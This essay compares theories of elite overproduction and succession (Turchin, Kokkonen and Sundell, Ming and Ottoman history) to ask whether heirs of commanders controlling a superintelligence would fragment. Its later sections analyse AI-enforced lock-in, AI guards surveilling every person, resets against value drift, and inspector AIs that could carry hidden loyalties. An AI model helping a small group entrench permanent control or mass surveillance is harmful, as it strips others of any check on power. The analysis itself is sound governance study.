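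Under Turchin's formula, the group could get rid of even that by making every heir sixteen times as rich as a founder. This is perhaps the formula's least convincing part when the office is supreme power, since many heirs would not accept money instead of a positional good.

Having one heir per position removes the growth completely, as the first column shows, but only if the siblings who were passed over stop being claimants. A younger daughter who everyone agrees could have been chosen still has a recognised ground for expecting power. If she and her children keep pressing that claim, a rule that names her brother decides who gets the seat but doesn't reduce the number of people who want it.

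The number of claimants also depends on whom they marry. Two children per couple roughly keeps an ordinary population stable, but the numbers in the table double because each descendant marries an outsider and passes the claim to both children. If the descendants married only one another, two children would replace two claimants, and the total would stay at ten. A ruling group might limit its numbers by marrying within itself, though ten families could not do this for long without marrying their cousins.

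### Why many wives shorten the cycle

Turchin accepts that the dynasties Ibn Khaldun described rose and fell quickly, but he attributes this to elite overproduction. In Christian societies, where each ruling man has one wife, elite families grow fairly slowly, and Turchin says the cycle lasts two or three centuries. Where ruling men commonly have several wives, they can have many more children, and the cycle takes a century or less.

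A moderate difference in family size is enough to produce this gap. Suppose that trouble begins when there are sixteen claimants for every position, and that a generation lasts thirty years. If each member of the elite has 1.4 heirs on average, it takes just over eight generations, or about 250 years. If each has 2.5 heirs, it takes about three generations, or 90 years. These numbers are invented, but they show that the cycle can run faster without the heirs being softer or less loyal.

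They also show why the length of a dynasty is poor evidence for either theory. Three or four generations give a ruling family time both to forget its founders and to multiply.

Turchin's modern example is Saudi Arabia, where the descendants of the founding king receive annual allowances. He expects the dynasty to fall when the allowances cost more than the oil revenue left after the state has paid to keep its other subjects content. Turchin, Grinin and colleagues (2006), in *Scientific prediction in historical sociology*, had already used the kingdom to work out how one might test such a forecast. Because the limit is financial, a richer state could delay its fall.

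The Mamluks, who ruled Egypt from 1250 to 1517, went to the opposite extreme. They were soldiers whom earlier Mamluks had bought as slaves, mostly Kipchaks and Circassians, and their sons could not become Mamluks. The size of the ruling elite therefore depended on how many slaves it bought rather than how many children it had. Turchin attributes the regime's long life to this arrangement. The regime survived a plague that, by his figure, killed more than half of Egypt's people, and fell only to the Ottoman army.

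Barring sons from power stopped claimants from accumulating over the generations, but it did nothing about rivalry among the Mamluks who already held commands, and officers deposed or murdered many of their sultans. A group of commanders who appointed all their successors and excluded their own children might face the same rivalry.

### Counter-elites, and how a cycle ends

Most surplus claimants never rebel. Some settle for a lesser career, and others keep trying for a position by ordinary means. Turchin uses the term "counter-elite" only for those whose frustration has radicalised them. They include people with new money or good degrees but no office to match, and younger sons of established families who are about to lose their rank. One of his examples is Egypt before the 2011 revolution. The share of young people with college degrees rose from under 2 per cent in 1995 to 10 per cent in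 2010, and graduates were much more likely to be unemployed than everyone else.

A counter-elite is more dangerous than most groups its size, because its members can often organise and pay for a movement. If ordinary people are also suffering, it can recruit them. Heirs to a superintelligence who were denied seats could seek support from the heirs who had them, particularly any who had recently lost a vote.

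Turchin thinks competition also damages cooperation by weakening the norms that keep elite members from treating one another as enemies. Ibn Khaldun, too, thought that rivalry for leadership destroys solidarity. Turchin adds a reason to expect rivalry to get worse over time, even in a group that began with plenty of goodwill.

The pressure lasts until enough claimants have gone. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of *Secular Cycles*, a book by Turchin and Sergey Nefedov, wars and disasters tend to reduce the number of nobles until the survivors can cooperate again.

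Better conditions for ordinary people may not bring peace immediately. After a plague or a long war, workers are scarce, so wages rise and the elite has less to divide. In the earlier example, the elite made up 2 per cent of the population and had a relative income of 30. If the relative wage rises from 0.8 to 1.2, the elite's relative income falls to 20 and elite mobilisation potential increases by half. High wages eventually shrink the elite by reversing the flow of people into it, but for some years they make the competition worse. This may be why elites can go on fighting long after the hunger that began the crisis is over.

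A surplus of claimants can also shrink without a massacre. Turchin estimates that the American elite became a smaller share of the population between the Great Depression and 1980, while wages mostly grew at least as fast as the economy. Hoyer (2025) describes other societies that came close to breakdown and then recovered through structural reform. Both routes require people to stop being claimants while they are still alive. Someone born into the lower ranks of a national elite can gradually leave it without anyone deciding that he should. This is harder to imagine in a group of ten families, where every heir knows which seat a parent or grandparent held.

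### Two models that start from individuals

Turchin's equations use aggregates such as elite numbers and average incomes. Alexander Jochim and Stefan Bornholdt, physicists at the University of Bremen, have tried to produce similar crises from rules about how individuals treat one another.

In *Circulation of Elites in an Adaptive Network Model*, Jochim and Bornholdt (2025) simulate an upper class of 10,000 people. Each person has one political view, and some people depend on others. At each step the simulation picks a person at random and a patron he depends on. If the two disagree, the patron replaces him with a newcomer who shares the patron's view. If they agree, the patron gains another dependant. People who already have power therefore gain more of it. Occasionally someone adopts a view that nobody has held before, or becomes dependent on another person at random. These random ties can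 give a minor figure a hold over a powerful one, as a damaging secret might.

The outcome depends mainly on how often new views appear. When they are rare, a single faction dominates for a long time, held together by a few very well-connected people. Once those people fall, another faction can take over, and these changes happen at roughly regular intervals. When new views are more common, the class alternates between long periods of unity and long periods in which no faction has a majority. Above a certain rate, the disunity is permanent.

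A simplified version shows why there is a threshold. The largest faction's share settles at about 1 − α/p, where α is the rate at which new views appear and p is the chance that one person replaces another when the two meet. A faction can stay dominant by removing opponents only while it removes them faster than new disagreements arise.

Without the random ties, everyone in the simulation ends up depending on one person, even though they all follow the same rules and nobody starts with an advantage. His faction then stays in power until he changes his mind, so he has captured the group more than united it.

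Jochim and Bornholdt also found that the dominant faction tends to lose ground among the ten best-connected people before it loses ground in the class as a whole. An observer could therefore get early warning of the faction's decline by watching those ten people, without knowing who depends on whom. This is less useful for a ruling group with only ten members, because those ten are the whole group.

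The simulation gives only indirect support to the theory of elite overproduction, because it contains no surplus of claimants. The number of people never changes, and Jochim and Bornholdt suggest adding a mechanism for overproduction in later work. If anything, the result shows that a ruling class can go through repeated factional crises without growing, as long as new disagreements arise and members use their power to remove opponents.

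Jochim and Bornholdt (2026), in *Regime change in a model for political opinion dynamics*, use even simpler rules. Their usual version has 2,500 people on a square grid, each with four neighbours. A person considers a neighbour's opinion and adopts it with a probability equal to the share of the whole population that holds it. Nobody returns to an opinion they have given up. In each round, every person gets one turn on average, and one person chosen at random takes up an entirely new opinion. An opinion can stand for loyalty to a particular elite, and changing it has the same effect in the model as replacing the person with a successor who thinks differently.

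These rules produce one takeover after another. The dominant opinion loses a few followers at a time, and they cannot return to it. For a long time little replaces it, because each new opinion has few holders and so spreads slowly. Eventually one gains enough holders to spread quickly, and it takes over the grid. The number of people changing their minds rises faster and faster, then falls at a fairly steady rate as the border between the two camps shrinks. Jochim and Bornholdt find peaks of roughly this shape in the records of internal wars in China.

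In the model, fragmentation rises before a takeover, well before the eventual winner has many followers, so a dominant faction is in most danger when its opponents are scattered and look harmless. Fragmentation is measured by the effective number of groups, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each group's share of the population. A committee that splits 6–4 has 1/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 1.9, effective groups, and ten people who all disagree make ten.

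The recurring takeovers don't depend on a careful choice of settings, which makes them more impressive than if they appeared only for particular values. But each dominant opinion declines as a direct result of the rule that nobody returns to an earlier opinion. Real heirs sometimes return to their grandparents' loyalties, and exiled dynasties have regained their thrones. The model has no offices, wages or debts, and its population is constant. A ruling group could therefore go through the same turnover with exactly one heir for every seat, if enough heirs in each generation wanted something their parents had not tried.

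## The institutional view: rules of succession decide

On the institutional view, forty grandchildren will fight over ten seats only if it is unclear who will get them. If everyone accepts that each seat goes to the holder's eldest child, the other thirty may be disappointed, but they have little reason to form a faction that nobody expects to win.

Most of the evidence comes from kings, because monarchs usually had to write down who would follow them, which modern dictators seldom do, and historians know how most of the monarchs' reigns ended.

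### Why rulers need heirs and fear them

A ruler's supporters stay loyal because he rewards them with offices, land or money and they expect him to continue. A dying ruler cannot promise this. If his supporters don't know who will follow him, they prepare to fight over the succession before he is dead, and one of them may seize power early, hoping the rest will rally to him. Kokkonen and Sundell (2014), in *Delivering Stability*, call this the coordination problem. A known heir solves it, because supporters can agree on him in advance and expect him to keep rewarding them.

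Naming an heir, however, creates a person who gains from the ruler's death. The political scientist John Herz called this the crown-prince problem in 1952. The heir will rule longer if he seizes power early, and he cannot be sure that the ruler won't change his mind. He also gains the means to seize power, since ambitious people ally themselves with the man who will soon hand out offices. *Last step to the throne*, a game-theoretic study, finds that the danger is greatest in the middle of the relationship, when the heir is strong enough to worry the ruler and the ruler still has enough years left to make replacing him worthwhile. In the same model, a fixed order of succession can make a clash more likely, because it limits the ruler's choice of heir.

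In 1987 the economist Gordon Tullock suggested that primogeniture, the rule that the eldest son inherits, avoids both problems. Suppose a king is 50 and will die at 65. His son of 25 will inherit at 40 by waiting, so he would be risking his life in a coup for only fifteen extra years on the throne. The king's brother of 48 would inherit at 63, if he lived that long, so by waiting he could lose almost the whole reign. Tullock's solution depends on the ruler dying at roughly the usual age. If an obedient superintelligence could keep a founder healthy for two centuries, even his youngest child would have as little reason to wait as the king's brother.

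Tullock's argument also leaves out the people who don't become heir. *Coup Risk and Designated Successors in Autocracies* (Sharman, 2023) points out that when a ruler names an heir, every other ambitious member of the regime learns that he has lost, and a coup may then be his only way to the top. In 2017 Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe dismissed his vice president, Emmerson Mnangagwa, to clear the way for his wife. The army sided with Mnangagwa, who overthrew Mugabe shortly afterwards.

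Mexico's ruling party avoided this by agreeing on the procedure in advance while keeping the choice secret. Near the end of each six-year term, the president picked his successor from the cabinet. He let three or four ministers appear to be in the running until the last moment, so the losers had no time to organise. Sharman counts eleven peaceful transfers of power under this system between 1934 and 2000. A succession rule can therefore work without naming anyone years ahead, provided everyone accepts who makes the choice.

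### European monarchs, 1000–1800

Kokkonen and Sundell tested Tullock's argument on 961 monarchs from 42 European states. Some states practised primogeniture, while in others the elite elected the king, usually from a single royal family. A third group, mostly Slavic, followed agnatic seniority, under which the throne passed from brother to brother before it reached the next generation. Kokkonen and Sundell counted a monarch as deposed if domestic opponents murdered him or forced him to abdicate, or if he died in a civil war.

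| Succession rule | Monarchs | Share deposed | Average reign | Average age gap between monarch and successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primogeniture | 451 | 16% | 21.6 years | 22.3 years |
| Election | 386 | 49% | 12.4 years | 15.3 years |
| Agnatic seniority | 124 | 57% | 9.1 years | 9.6 years |

These shares could mislead, because primogeniture spread during centuries in which Europeans were killing fewer of their kings anyway. Kokkonen and Sundell therefore compared the risk of deposition at the same point in a reign and adjusted for the date. The risk was 75 per cent lower under primogeniture than under election, and still 63 per cent lower after they adjusted for parliaments, religion, foreign threats and the age of the state. Twelve states changed their succession rule during the period, and when Kokkonen and Sundell compared each state only with itself, the risk was 66 per cent lower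 under primogeniture. Parliaments were associated with about half the risk in comparisons between states, but with no clear reduction within them.

Agnatic seniority produces an undisputed heir, yet within states, rulers under it faced 2.6 times the risk they faced under election. Kokkonen and Sundell conclude that a ruler is safer with no clear heir than with one of about his own age. I am less confident in this conclusion than in the result on primogeniture, because it rests on 124 monarchs and the gap between seniority and election largely disappears in comparisons across states after accounting for other differences.

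If it holds, ten commanders who filled empty seats with people of their own age would be choosing the most dangerous kind of heir.

Kokkonen and Sundell also found that monarchs succeeded by a brother were four times as likely to be deposed as those succeeded by a son. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the deposition may have determined who succeeded. Someone who overthrows a king seldom crowns the king's son.

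A weak king may both lose his throne and provoke a war, which makes it hard to tell whether successions themselves cause violence. *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe* (2020) addresses this problem with data on 28 states over 800 years, relying on natural deaths, whose timing nobody chose. Successions still raised the risk of civil war substantially, and wars of succession declined drastically as hereditary monarchies replaced elective ones.

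Jørgen Møller joined Kokkonen and Sundell to write *The Politics of Succession* (2022), which covers 27 monarchies. In *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death*, Kokkonen and Sundell report the book's finding that primogeniture was associated with fewer civil wars at successions, fewer coups and longer-lived dynasties. They admit that primogeniture is a poor way to find a competent ruler, but they think uncertainty does more harm than incompetence.

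Primogeniture may have produced less competent rulers. In their earlier study, it at first made it more likely that foreign enemies would remove a king, and it became an advantage only after two or three centuries. All eleven states that used election or seniority throughout the period eventually lost their independence, nine of them to conquest. Of the nineteen that always practised primogeniture, ten survived and only Mallorca was conquered.

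A settled succession may even turn relatives into allies. Krishnarajan, Møller and Sundell find that siblings and children helped protect European monarchs from their own elites and foreign powers. The rulers Ibn Khaldun described, by contrast, had most to fear from their kin. The difference may arise because a younger brother with little prospect of the throne does best by keeping his family on it.

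### Modern autocracies

*The Strategic Logic of Authoritarian Leadership Succession*, an undergraduate thesis by Lee (2026), estimates that authoritarian regimes had a formal successor in place only about 21 per cent of the time between 1966 and 2023, and a hereditary one about 3 per cent. Lee asks why so few rulers have an heir if having one makes a ruler safer, and answers with a game-theoretic model in which naming an heir usually makes the ruler less safe, because the elites passed over may strike before the heir grows too strong.

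*Hereditary Succession in Modern Autocracies* (2007), by the political scientist Jason Brownlee, covers 258 post-war autocrats who were not monarchs. When a ruler had risen through a party, his successor usually came from that party. The elite tended to accept a ruler's son if no party had ever chosen a ruler. This fits Tullock's idea that people outside the family may prefer an heir they didn't choose to a struggle they could lose. The finding explains why elites accept sons, but it doesn't show that regimes with a hereditary heir last longer.

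Meng (2021), in *Winning the Game of Thrones*, finds that African autocracies whose constitutions made the vice president the successor were more likely to transfer power peacefully. Meng attributes this to the vice president's control of money and appointments, which discourages other factions from challenging him. Having a successor without his own power base did little to help.

Succession rules are hard to design because an heir strong enough to take over peacefully would also, Herz thought, be tempted to take over early. Tanzania has run this risk. Meng reports in *Constraining Dictatorship* that its presidents seldom changed vice presidents, so the elite could see who was next. In Guinea, by contrast, Sékou Touré accepted very few constraints of any kind.

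### What to do with the other heirs

A ruler who chooses one heir must still deal with the others. Rulers have tried killing them, locking them up, paying them and making them wait, and each method had drawbacks.

| Arrangement | Period | Position of the other heirs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| European primogeniture | Dominant in most large states by 1300 | Kept their rank, and often land, without the throne | Child kings and incompetent ones |
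| Ottoman fratricide | Fifteenth century to 1603 | Died when a brother won the throne | Wars between princes, and a dynasty that nearly died out |
| Ottoman confinement | From the early seventeenth century | Lived under guard in the palace | Untrained sultans, with replacements close at hand |
| Mamluk recruitment | 1250–1517 | Stayed outside the main army | Frequent coups |
| Ming stipends | 1402–1644 | Drew pay, but held no troops and almost no offices | Stipends that outgrew the revenue |
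| Saudi succession by brothers | 1953–2015 | Waited their turn, often as ministers or governors | Elderly kings, and no agreed way to choose among grandsons |

European kings could settle the succession more easily than the other rulers because monogamy left them with fewer sons to pass over. Kokkonen and Sundell give much of the credit to the Catholic Church, whose marriage rules also prevented rivalry between the mothers of possible heirs. The success of primogeniture therefore counts only partly against Turchin, since the rule worked best where there were few claimants.

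The Ottomans had many more princes. Sharman notes that for about two centuries they had no formal rule of succession. The sultan sent his sons to govern provinces, and when he died they raced for the capital. Whoever won over the court and the army became sultan, and the others died. A law code of Mehmed II, who conquered Constantinople in 1453, expressly allowed a new sultan to kill his brothers for the good order of the world. Mehmed III killed nineteen of his brothers in 1595.

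By 1603 the only males left in the Ottoman dynasty were the thirteen-year-old sultan, Ahmed I, and his younger brother Mustafa. Ahmed let Mustafa live, and Mustafa took the throne in 1617. After that the oldest male of the family usually inherited, and the other princes lived in confinement, where they could not normally father children. Süleyman II had been confined for about forty years when he became sultan in 1687.

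Confinement was kinder than fratricide, but it made sultans less secure. Of the eight reigns that began between 1451 and 1603, only one ended in deposition, when Selim I forced out his father in 1512. Of the ten that began between 1617 and 1703, seven ended that way. The seventeenth century was also a time of inflation and military trouble, so the new rule does not explain the whole difference. But rebels could now replace a sultan with a prince confined in the palace, whereas a sultan who had killed his brothers could be replaced only by a son. The rebels always chose another member of the family, which helps to explain how the dynasty lasted until 1922 despite its rulers' insecurity.

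The Mamluks did not always exclude their own sons from the throne. Between 1341 and 1382, twelve sons, grandsons and great-grandsons of the sultan al-Nasir Muhammad reigned in turn, so *Storm from the Steppes* (Smith 2025) slightly overstates the case when it describes the sultanate as having no hereditary element. Many of the twelve were children, and the commanders governed for them. A powerless boy suited commanders who distrusted one another, because none of them had to accept a rival as sultan. The arrangement ended when one commander, Barquq, felt strong enough to take the throne himself. A committee of equals might choose a powerless leader for the same reason, but the arrangement would last only until one member felt strong enough to take over.

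### The Ming clan

The Ming dynasty of China made the largest attempt to pay claimants not to contest the throne. Its founder, who reigned from 1368 to 1398, had 26 sons and gave several of them armies to guard the frontier. His eldest son died before him, so the throne went to a grandson. One of the new emperor's uncles, the Prince of Yan, rebelled in 1399 and took the throne three years later.

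The uncle knew from experience what an armed prince could do, so he and his successors took away the princes' troops. They also barred the clan from government office and ordinary trades, and required princes to get permission to leave their cities. In return, every man descended from the founder in the male line received a title and a yearly stipend, ranging from 10,000 measures of grain for a senior prince to 200 for the lowest rank.

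The clan grew from 58 people in the founder's time to about 8,200 in 1529, more than 28,000 in 1569 and more than 60,000 in the 1590s. In the sixteenth century it doubled roughly every 22 years. In 1562 the official Lin Run warned the emperor that the provinces sent four million measures of grain a year to the capital, while the clan's stipends came to 8.53 million. In Shanxi province the stipends were twice the grain kept for local use. The government never paid the stipends in full. It cut rates, fell behind and paid partly in nearly worthless paper money, and many distant cousins were destitute.

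The Ming princes still rarely rebelled. After the Prince of Yan's victory, imperial relatives rose in 1426, 1510 and 1519, and loyal troops put down each revolt within two months. Peasant rebels, not princes, took Beijing in 1644. Judging only by the number of heirs per throne, we would expect Ming China to have been among the most unstable states in history. Evidently, a very large surplus of claimants can stay quiet for more than two centuries if someone pays and disarms them.

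Disarmament probably mattered more than the pay, since the clan stayed quiet even when the stipends failed to arrive. Distance from the throne must have helped too, because a tenth cousin had the right ancestor but no realistic hope of success.

But the princes still had claims to the throne, and after Beijing fell, several of them tried to continue the dynasty in the south. In late 1646 two of them declared themselves emperor in the same province, Guangdong, and their armies fought each other while the Manchu conquerors advanced. The heirs to a superintelligence could easily afford the stipends, but they would have to trust whoever controlled the machines that disarmed the surplus heirs.

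### The end of the Saudi rule

Kokkonen and Sundell recount that Abd al-Aziz, the founder of modern Saudi Arabia, feared that a dispute over the succession would destroy the state. He died in 1953, leaving more than thirty sons, and for six decades the crown passed among them. Senior princes forced out King Saud in 1964 in favour of his brother Faisal, and a nephew shot Faisal dead in 1975. But passing the crown from brother to brother let the family put off choosing which branch of grandsons would inherit.

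The Saudi royal family could not indefinitely delay passing the throne to the next generation. Two crown princes died of old age or illness in 2011 and 2012, and Salman was 79 when he became king in January 2015. He first kept a half-brother as heir, but within months replaced him with a nephew, Muhammad bin Nayef, and in June 2017 replaced the nephew with his own son, Mohammed bin Salman. That November the authorities detained dozens of princes and businessmen, and the king dismissed a son of the previous king from command of the National Guard, one of the family's two main armed forces.

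The king broke no written law, since the constitution of 1992 let him choose his heir. The family had a council to approve such choices, and 31 of its 34 members reportedly backed the change in 2017. A custom and the division of military command among different brothers had protected the other branches. Once one branch controlled the armed forces, the council did not protect the others.

### Does a rule create unity or record it?

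The Saudi case suggests an objection to the institutional view, which is that people keep a rule only while someone strong enough wants it kept. If a united elite makes both the rule and the peace possible, a state with a good succession rule will be peaceful, but the rule will not be the reason.

Smith's study of more than 300 Eurasian dynasties supports part of this objection. Rulers reigned for about 15 years on average where a single son inherited and about six years elsewhere. Yet this custom vanished from much of Asia, and Smith's evidence suggests that the people who do the fighting largely decide which succession rules survive. Smith argues that the custom lasted only where Inner Asian cavalry did not dominate warfare. A cavalry commander could take his riders to another patron, and he wanted a leader who would win battles, not a boy with a perfect claim. Smith scored each dynasty's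 reliance on such cavalry from 0 to 2, and each extra point lowered the chance of father-to-son succession by at least 31 percentage points. The Bahmani rulers of central India adopted eldest-son succession after they lost steady access to these horsemen.

Sharman raises a similar doubt about modern vice presidents. He used a machine-learning model to estimate the yearly risk of a coup in 103 countries between 1961 and 2006. When that risk rose by ten percentage points, the chance that an autocracy had a vice president fell by roughly four to five and a half points, from an average of about 20 per cent. If secure rulers are more likely to appoint successors, studies may credit successors with security that the rulers already had.

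Sharman's result has its own weakness, because officers who seize power often suspend the constitution. In his example of El Salvador, the junta suspended the vice presidency after its October 1979 coup, and the estimated risk peaked the following year. The coup may have removed the vice president, whatever the risk was beforehand.

Meng expects the opposite, that rulers who fear a violent transition are the ones who write succession rules. Meng also finds that leaders who began weak and accepted such constraints faced fewer coup attempts than weak leaders who did not. The disagreement matters because the studies overstate what rules achieve if secure rulers adopt them, and understate it if frightened rulers do.

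The European evidence comes closer to an answer but does not settle it. Comparing a state with itself removes lasting differences such as geography, but a king strong enough to impose primogeniture may have been strong enough to keep his throne anyway. Kokkonen and Sundell also counted a succession law only if at least one succession had followed it and the new monarch had survived his first year. This sensibly excluded laws that existed only on paper, but it also meant they compared rules that powerful people had already shown they were willing to obey. Natural deaths make the timing of a succession accidental, but not the choice of rule.

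Births offer a better test, because a group's unity doesn't determine whether its ruler has a son. Smith cites work by Acharya and Lee, who found fewer succession disputes where European rulers happened to have male heirs. Having a clear heir therefore seems to prevent conflict, at least among people who already accept that sons inherit. The statistics provide much less evidence about how a group comes to accept such a rule, or whether it can keep one under strain.

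Some successions have also worked with very little help from rules. Goldring and Ward (2025), in *Authoritarian Survival and Leadership Succession in North Korea and Beyond*, argue that the Kims did this twice. Each time, the old ruler built up supporters for his heir from outside his own inner circle. Once in power, the heir used these supporters to push his father's associates aside, and later turned on some of the supporters too. The family kept power, but the ruling group around it did not stay together.

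Nobles who could not hope for the crown themselves gave primogeniture in Europe much of its force, because they wanted to know who would honour their lands and offices. The heirs to ten seats would have no comparable group to uphold their rule of succession, unless the AI itself enforced it.

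## The view that advanced AI would end the cycle

An AI could uphold a succession rule for the heirs of ten commanders much as European nobles upheld primogeniture, and it could keep upholding the rule long after everyone who remembered the original agreement had died. If so, the history of dynasties may be a poor guide to what would happen, because every dynasty relied on people to carry out its rules.

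Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) make the most detailed case for this view in *AGI and Lock-in*. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. They argue that AGI would make it feasible to build an institution that pursued almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions, but they say much less about whether anyone will do it. They don't assume superintelligence, and they regard the problem of controlling an AI's goals as unsolved. The ten commanders would start with a more capable system that already obeys them.

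Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in as something that happens at a particular time. Before then, it is quite uncertain how some important feature of the world will turn out in the long run. Afterwards, far fewer outcomes have any serious chance. The philosopher Toby Ord had defined lock-in as a condition in which key features of civilisation are almost impossible to change. They avoid this definition because it depends on who is supposed to be able to make the change. For example, an AI built to dislike a change might have the power to make it and still never do so. On their definition, a ruling group has not locked in its policy if its next vote could go either way, even if nobody outside the group can influence the vote.

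### Storing a goal exactly

Ibn Khaldun thought that each generation of a ruling family knew less of what its founder had known. Writing only partly prevents this loss. For example, the people who wrote the Bible didn't record enough of their views for us to know what they would have thought about a dilemma that a new technology has created.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest storing a whole mind instead. This could be an emulation of a founder, meaning software that reproduces how that person's brain works, or an AI that had questioned the founders at length about how they wanted it to apply their principles in unusual cases. Later generations could then ask it new questions.

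Digital copies also need not deteriorate. Suppose that each copy of a record has a 1 per cent chance of containing an error at a given point, and that errors in different copies are independent. If an institution keeps three copies and goes by the majority, the chance of a wrong reading falls to about 1 in 3,400. With five copies it is about 1 in 100,000. Engineers have more efficient methods, but even this simple one achieves high accuracy with a few copies. The calculation fails if one event damages all the copies, so the institution would keep them in many places. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all.

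This would make the founders' wishes available to their great-grandchildren in much more detail than any dynasty has managed, but it would not make the great-grandchildren share those wishes. The argument therefore depends on handing the work of government to AI systems that do share them.

### Keeping the AI faithful

An AI could store its goal perfectly and still come to act differently. It has to learn about the world to be useful, and its values may not be separate from the rest of its thinking. Human values seem to be mixed up with habits and intuitions that change with experience. If AI systems are similar, forty years of work might change their values too.

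The proposed remedy is to restart the stored minds. Suppose the founders' charter gives each of the ten families one seat, an heir has himself copied, and it is unclear whether his family now has one commander or two. The institution could start a stored mind in its original state, tell it only what it needed to know, and ask for a ruling. That ruling might depend on the order in which the mind heard the facts, so the institution could start many copies, give each a different summary, and let them debate before voting.

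Systems doing everyday work could return to a tested state after each task. Where a job required long experience, less experienced copies could check the results. The institution could keep its systems away from any argument that regularly changed their values. If it were fearful enough, it could even halt philosophy and technological progress so that its AI never faced a question the founders had not considered.

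Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are less confident about this step than about storage, because they have no argument that rules out every possible source of drift. Many of their checks also require examiners at least as capable as the system being examined. For a superintelligence, only another superintelligence would qualify, and copies of the same system might share the same fault. Still, the checks don't have to be perfect to do better than a royal family, which hands its values to new people every thirty years or so and has never been able to reset any of those people.

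### Guards who never change sides

Rulers have lost power to invaders, old age, new technologies that favoured new ways of life, and rebels. *AGI and Lock-in* divides rebellions into those that a regime's essential supporters started or allowed, and those that succeeded even though its supporters stayed loyal. If AI systems that shared the regime's goals did the work of soldiers and officials, the first kind could not happen. The regime could prevent the second kind by making its forces overwhelmingly stronger than everyone else's.

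Cost would probably not stop a regime from assigning one AI to watch each person around the clock. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain, or possibly more. At that price, the surveillance would have cost nearly $90,000 per person per year if the software had existed. But the price of computing has historically fallen between sixfold and three-hundredfold every decade. Even at the slowest of those rates, the annual cost would fall to about $400 per person after thirty years. Current hardware is approaching physical limits, so the trend may not last that long, though AGI could make the regime much richer. For Ibn Khaldun's rulers, by contrast, soldiers became more expensive with each generation.

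Such guards would also make Turchin's counter-elites much less dangerous, since money and followers would be of little use against machines that nobody could persuade or bribe.

### An AI that enforces a bargain

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest a way for rulers to bind themselves even though no court stands above them. Groups that disagree about much but can accept a compromise could design an AI whose goal is to uphold that compromise, and give it enough military power to do so. In one sense this AI would be the real ruler. But if its only goal were to uphold the compromise, the parties would have much less to fear from it than from a general or a king.

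The parties would still need a way to check that nobody had tampered with the enforcer. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, had described an arrangement for two states that distrust each other and staff their governments with brain emulations. The states sign a treaty banning some dangerous technology, and each contributes copies of its own emulations to joint inspection teams. The teams run inside a program whose code anyone can read. Everyone can see what the inspectors see, and each inspector has an independent way to raise the alarm. The inspectors may send only short, public messages, so it is hard to hide a code in them. They also return regularly to an earlier saved state, so they forget any military secrets they have learned.

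Ten commanders could adapt this by each contributing an inspector. This would work best if every commander could build or at least test an inspector without help from the others. That may be difficult if they all depend on one superintelligence, because any hidden loyalty in the system could carry over to all ten inspectors. Shulman's two states, by contrast, each begin with their own emulations and armies.

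An enforcer also can't bring about the agreement it is meant to enforce. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think getting the parties to agree is a significantly larger obstacle than the economic cost. The founders might reach an agreement while they still trust one another, which is a reason to settle the terms early. But then their grandchildren would live under terms that other people had negotiated, and a machine would enforce those terms whether or not the grandchildren still approved of them.

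### Everything except the commanders

The argument depends on whether anyone can still change the institution's values. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman observe that an institution whose values depend on certain people's decisions could be "stable in the face of everything but those people's decisions". An AI that obeys its commanders is an institution of this kind.

The safeguards described so far would all help keep such an AI obedient. Error correction would preserve the list of authorised commanders, and frequent resets would keep the AI from developing loyalties of its own. The machine army would carry out any valid order from its commanders. If six of them could validly order it to arrest the other four, then the better the safeguards worked, the more certain the arrest would be. The safeguards would therefore protect the group from nearly everyone except its own members, and Svolik found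 that insiders remove most of the rulers who fall by force.

A fixed charter, unlike the other versions of this view, would end the cycle, because it would leave nobody in command, including the founders. Suppose the founders instructed the AI to divide its work equally among their descendants forever and never to accept an amendment. The heirs would then be beneficiaries instead of commanders. They might detest each other and form factions, but no faction could get more out of the AI by winning.

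Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede that almost nobody may want to build an institution whose goal they could not later change. People who had taken great risks to win command of an AI seem especially unlikely to give it up at once. They would also have a defensible reason for keeping it, since a charter written in the first year would probably contain mistakes.

The founders could compromise by locking in only some rules. *AGI and Lock-in* mentions institutions that resist all change except from a few approved sources, such as voting or moral reflection. The ten might lock in who votes and how seats pass to heirs, and leave everything else to later commanders. No heir could then take a seat by force. But the heirs would still have plenty to disagree about, and whoever could amend the locked-in part could reopen everything it settled. Requiring unanimity, as in *AI 2027*, would make amendment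 hard but not impossible.

A group could also lock things in gradually. It might begin with enough stability for a few decades, extend that to a few centuries, and decide only later which values to make permanent. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that this makes the process easier to start, because nobody has to commit all the resources or settle every question in advance. One risk for a group of founders is that their heirs may have to settle the questions they postpone, and may trust each other less than the founders did.

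### Would it help if nobody aged?

If commanders' decisions are the remaining weakness, one response is to keep the same commanders. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours uses the term "stable totalitarianism" for a totalitarian regime that lasts for many millennia or forever. In its overview of the subject, succession is the last obstacle for a regime that has already eliminated its rivals at home and abroad. AI might remove that obstacle by helping the ruler live longer, or by pursuing the ruler's goals after his death.

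80,000 Hours puts the risk of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century below 1 per cent. This figure is the product of several rough guesses, including a 5 per cent chance that a dictator would succeed if permanent rule were possible and he attempted it. Both numbers are low partly because 80,000 Hours expects the rest of the world to resist. They offer little reassurance about the ten commanders, who might face little resistance if they already held supreme power through a superintelligence.

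The economist Bryan Caplan thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that Stalin would still be ruling Russia if his efforts to make himself immortal had succeeded. Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, disagreed in an interview published as *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). Sandberg had used databases of political leaders to estimate how age affects a ruler's chance of losing power. He then modelled a world in which authoritarian leaders didn't age. On average, they stayed in power only four years longer than the usual twelve years or so.

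The gain is small because old age seldom ends a dictator's rule. Sandberg says most dictators fall to the dangerous people around them. The risk is high at first, when a new ruler has many enemies, and drops as he gets rid of them. Later it slowly rises again, partly because he is ageing.

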